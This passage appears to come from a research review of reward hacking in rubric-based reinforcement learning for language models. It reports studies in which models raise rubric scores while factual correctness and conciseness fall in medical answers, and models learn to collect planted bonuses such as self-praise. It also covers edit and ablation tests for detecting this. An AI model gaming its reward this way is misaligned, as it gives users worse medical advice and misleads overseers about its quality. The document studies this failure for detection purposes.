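Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model can satisfy its rubric better while its answers get worse. In medicine, after training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of requests when it saw the rubric. When it didn't see the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that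 rewarded including something, and less than 9 per cent was on criteria that rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. A breakdown of the reward would therefore show the improvement in completeness but very little of what got worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar failure. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria so that a response had to meet all of them raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below where it was before training.

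The researchers could see part of the problem without training a model. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Tests like this can show what a reward encourages more clearly than its list of criteria does.

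A breakdown by criterion also misses any preference of the judge that is not in the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. One model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a bonus. None of the rubric's criteria rewarded self-praise, so a breakdown by criterion could not have explained it.

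A direct way to test whether a criterion explains a behaviour is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. With thirty criteria, this would take thirty extra training runs, and testing every pair for interactions would take another 435. Sorting the criteria into five groups would reduce this to five runs for the groups and ten for the pairs, but would not show which criterion within a group was responsible.
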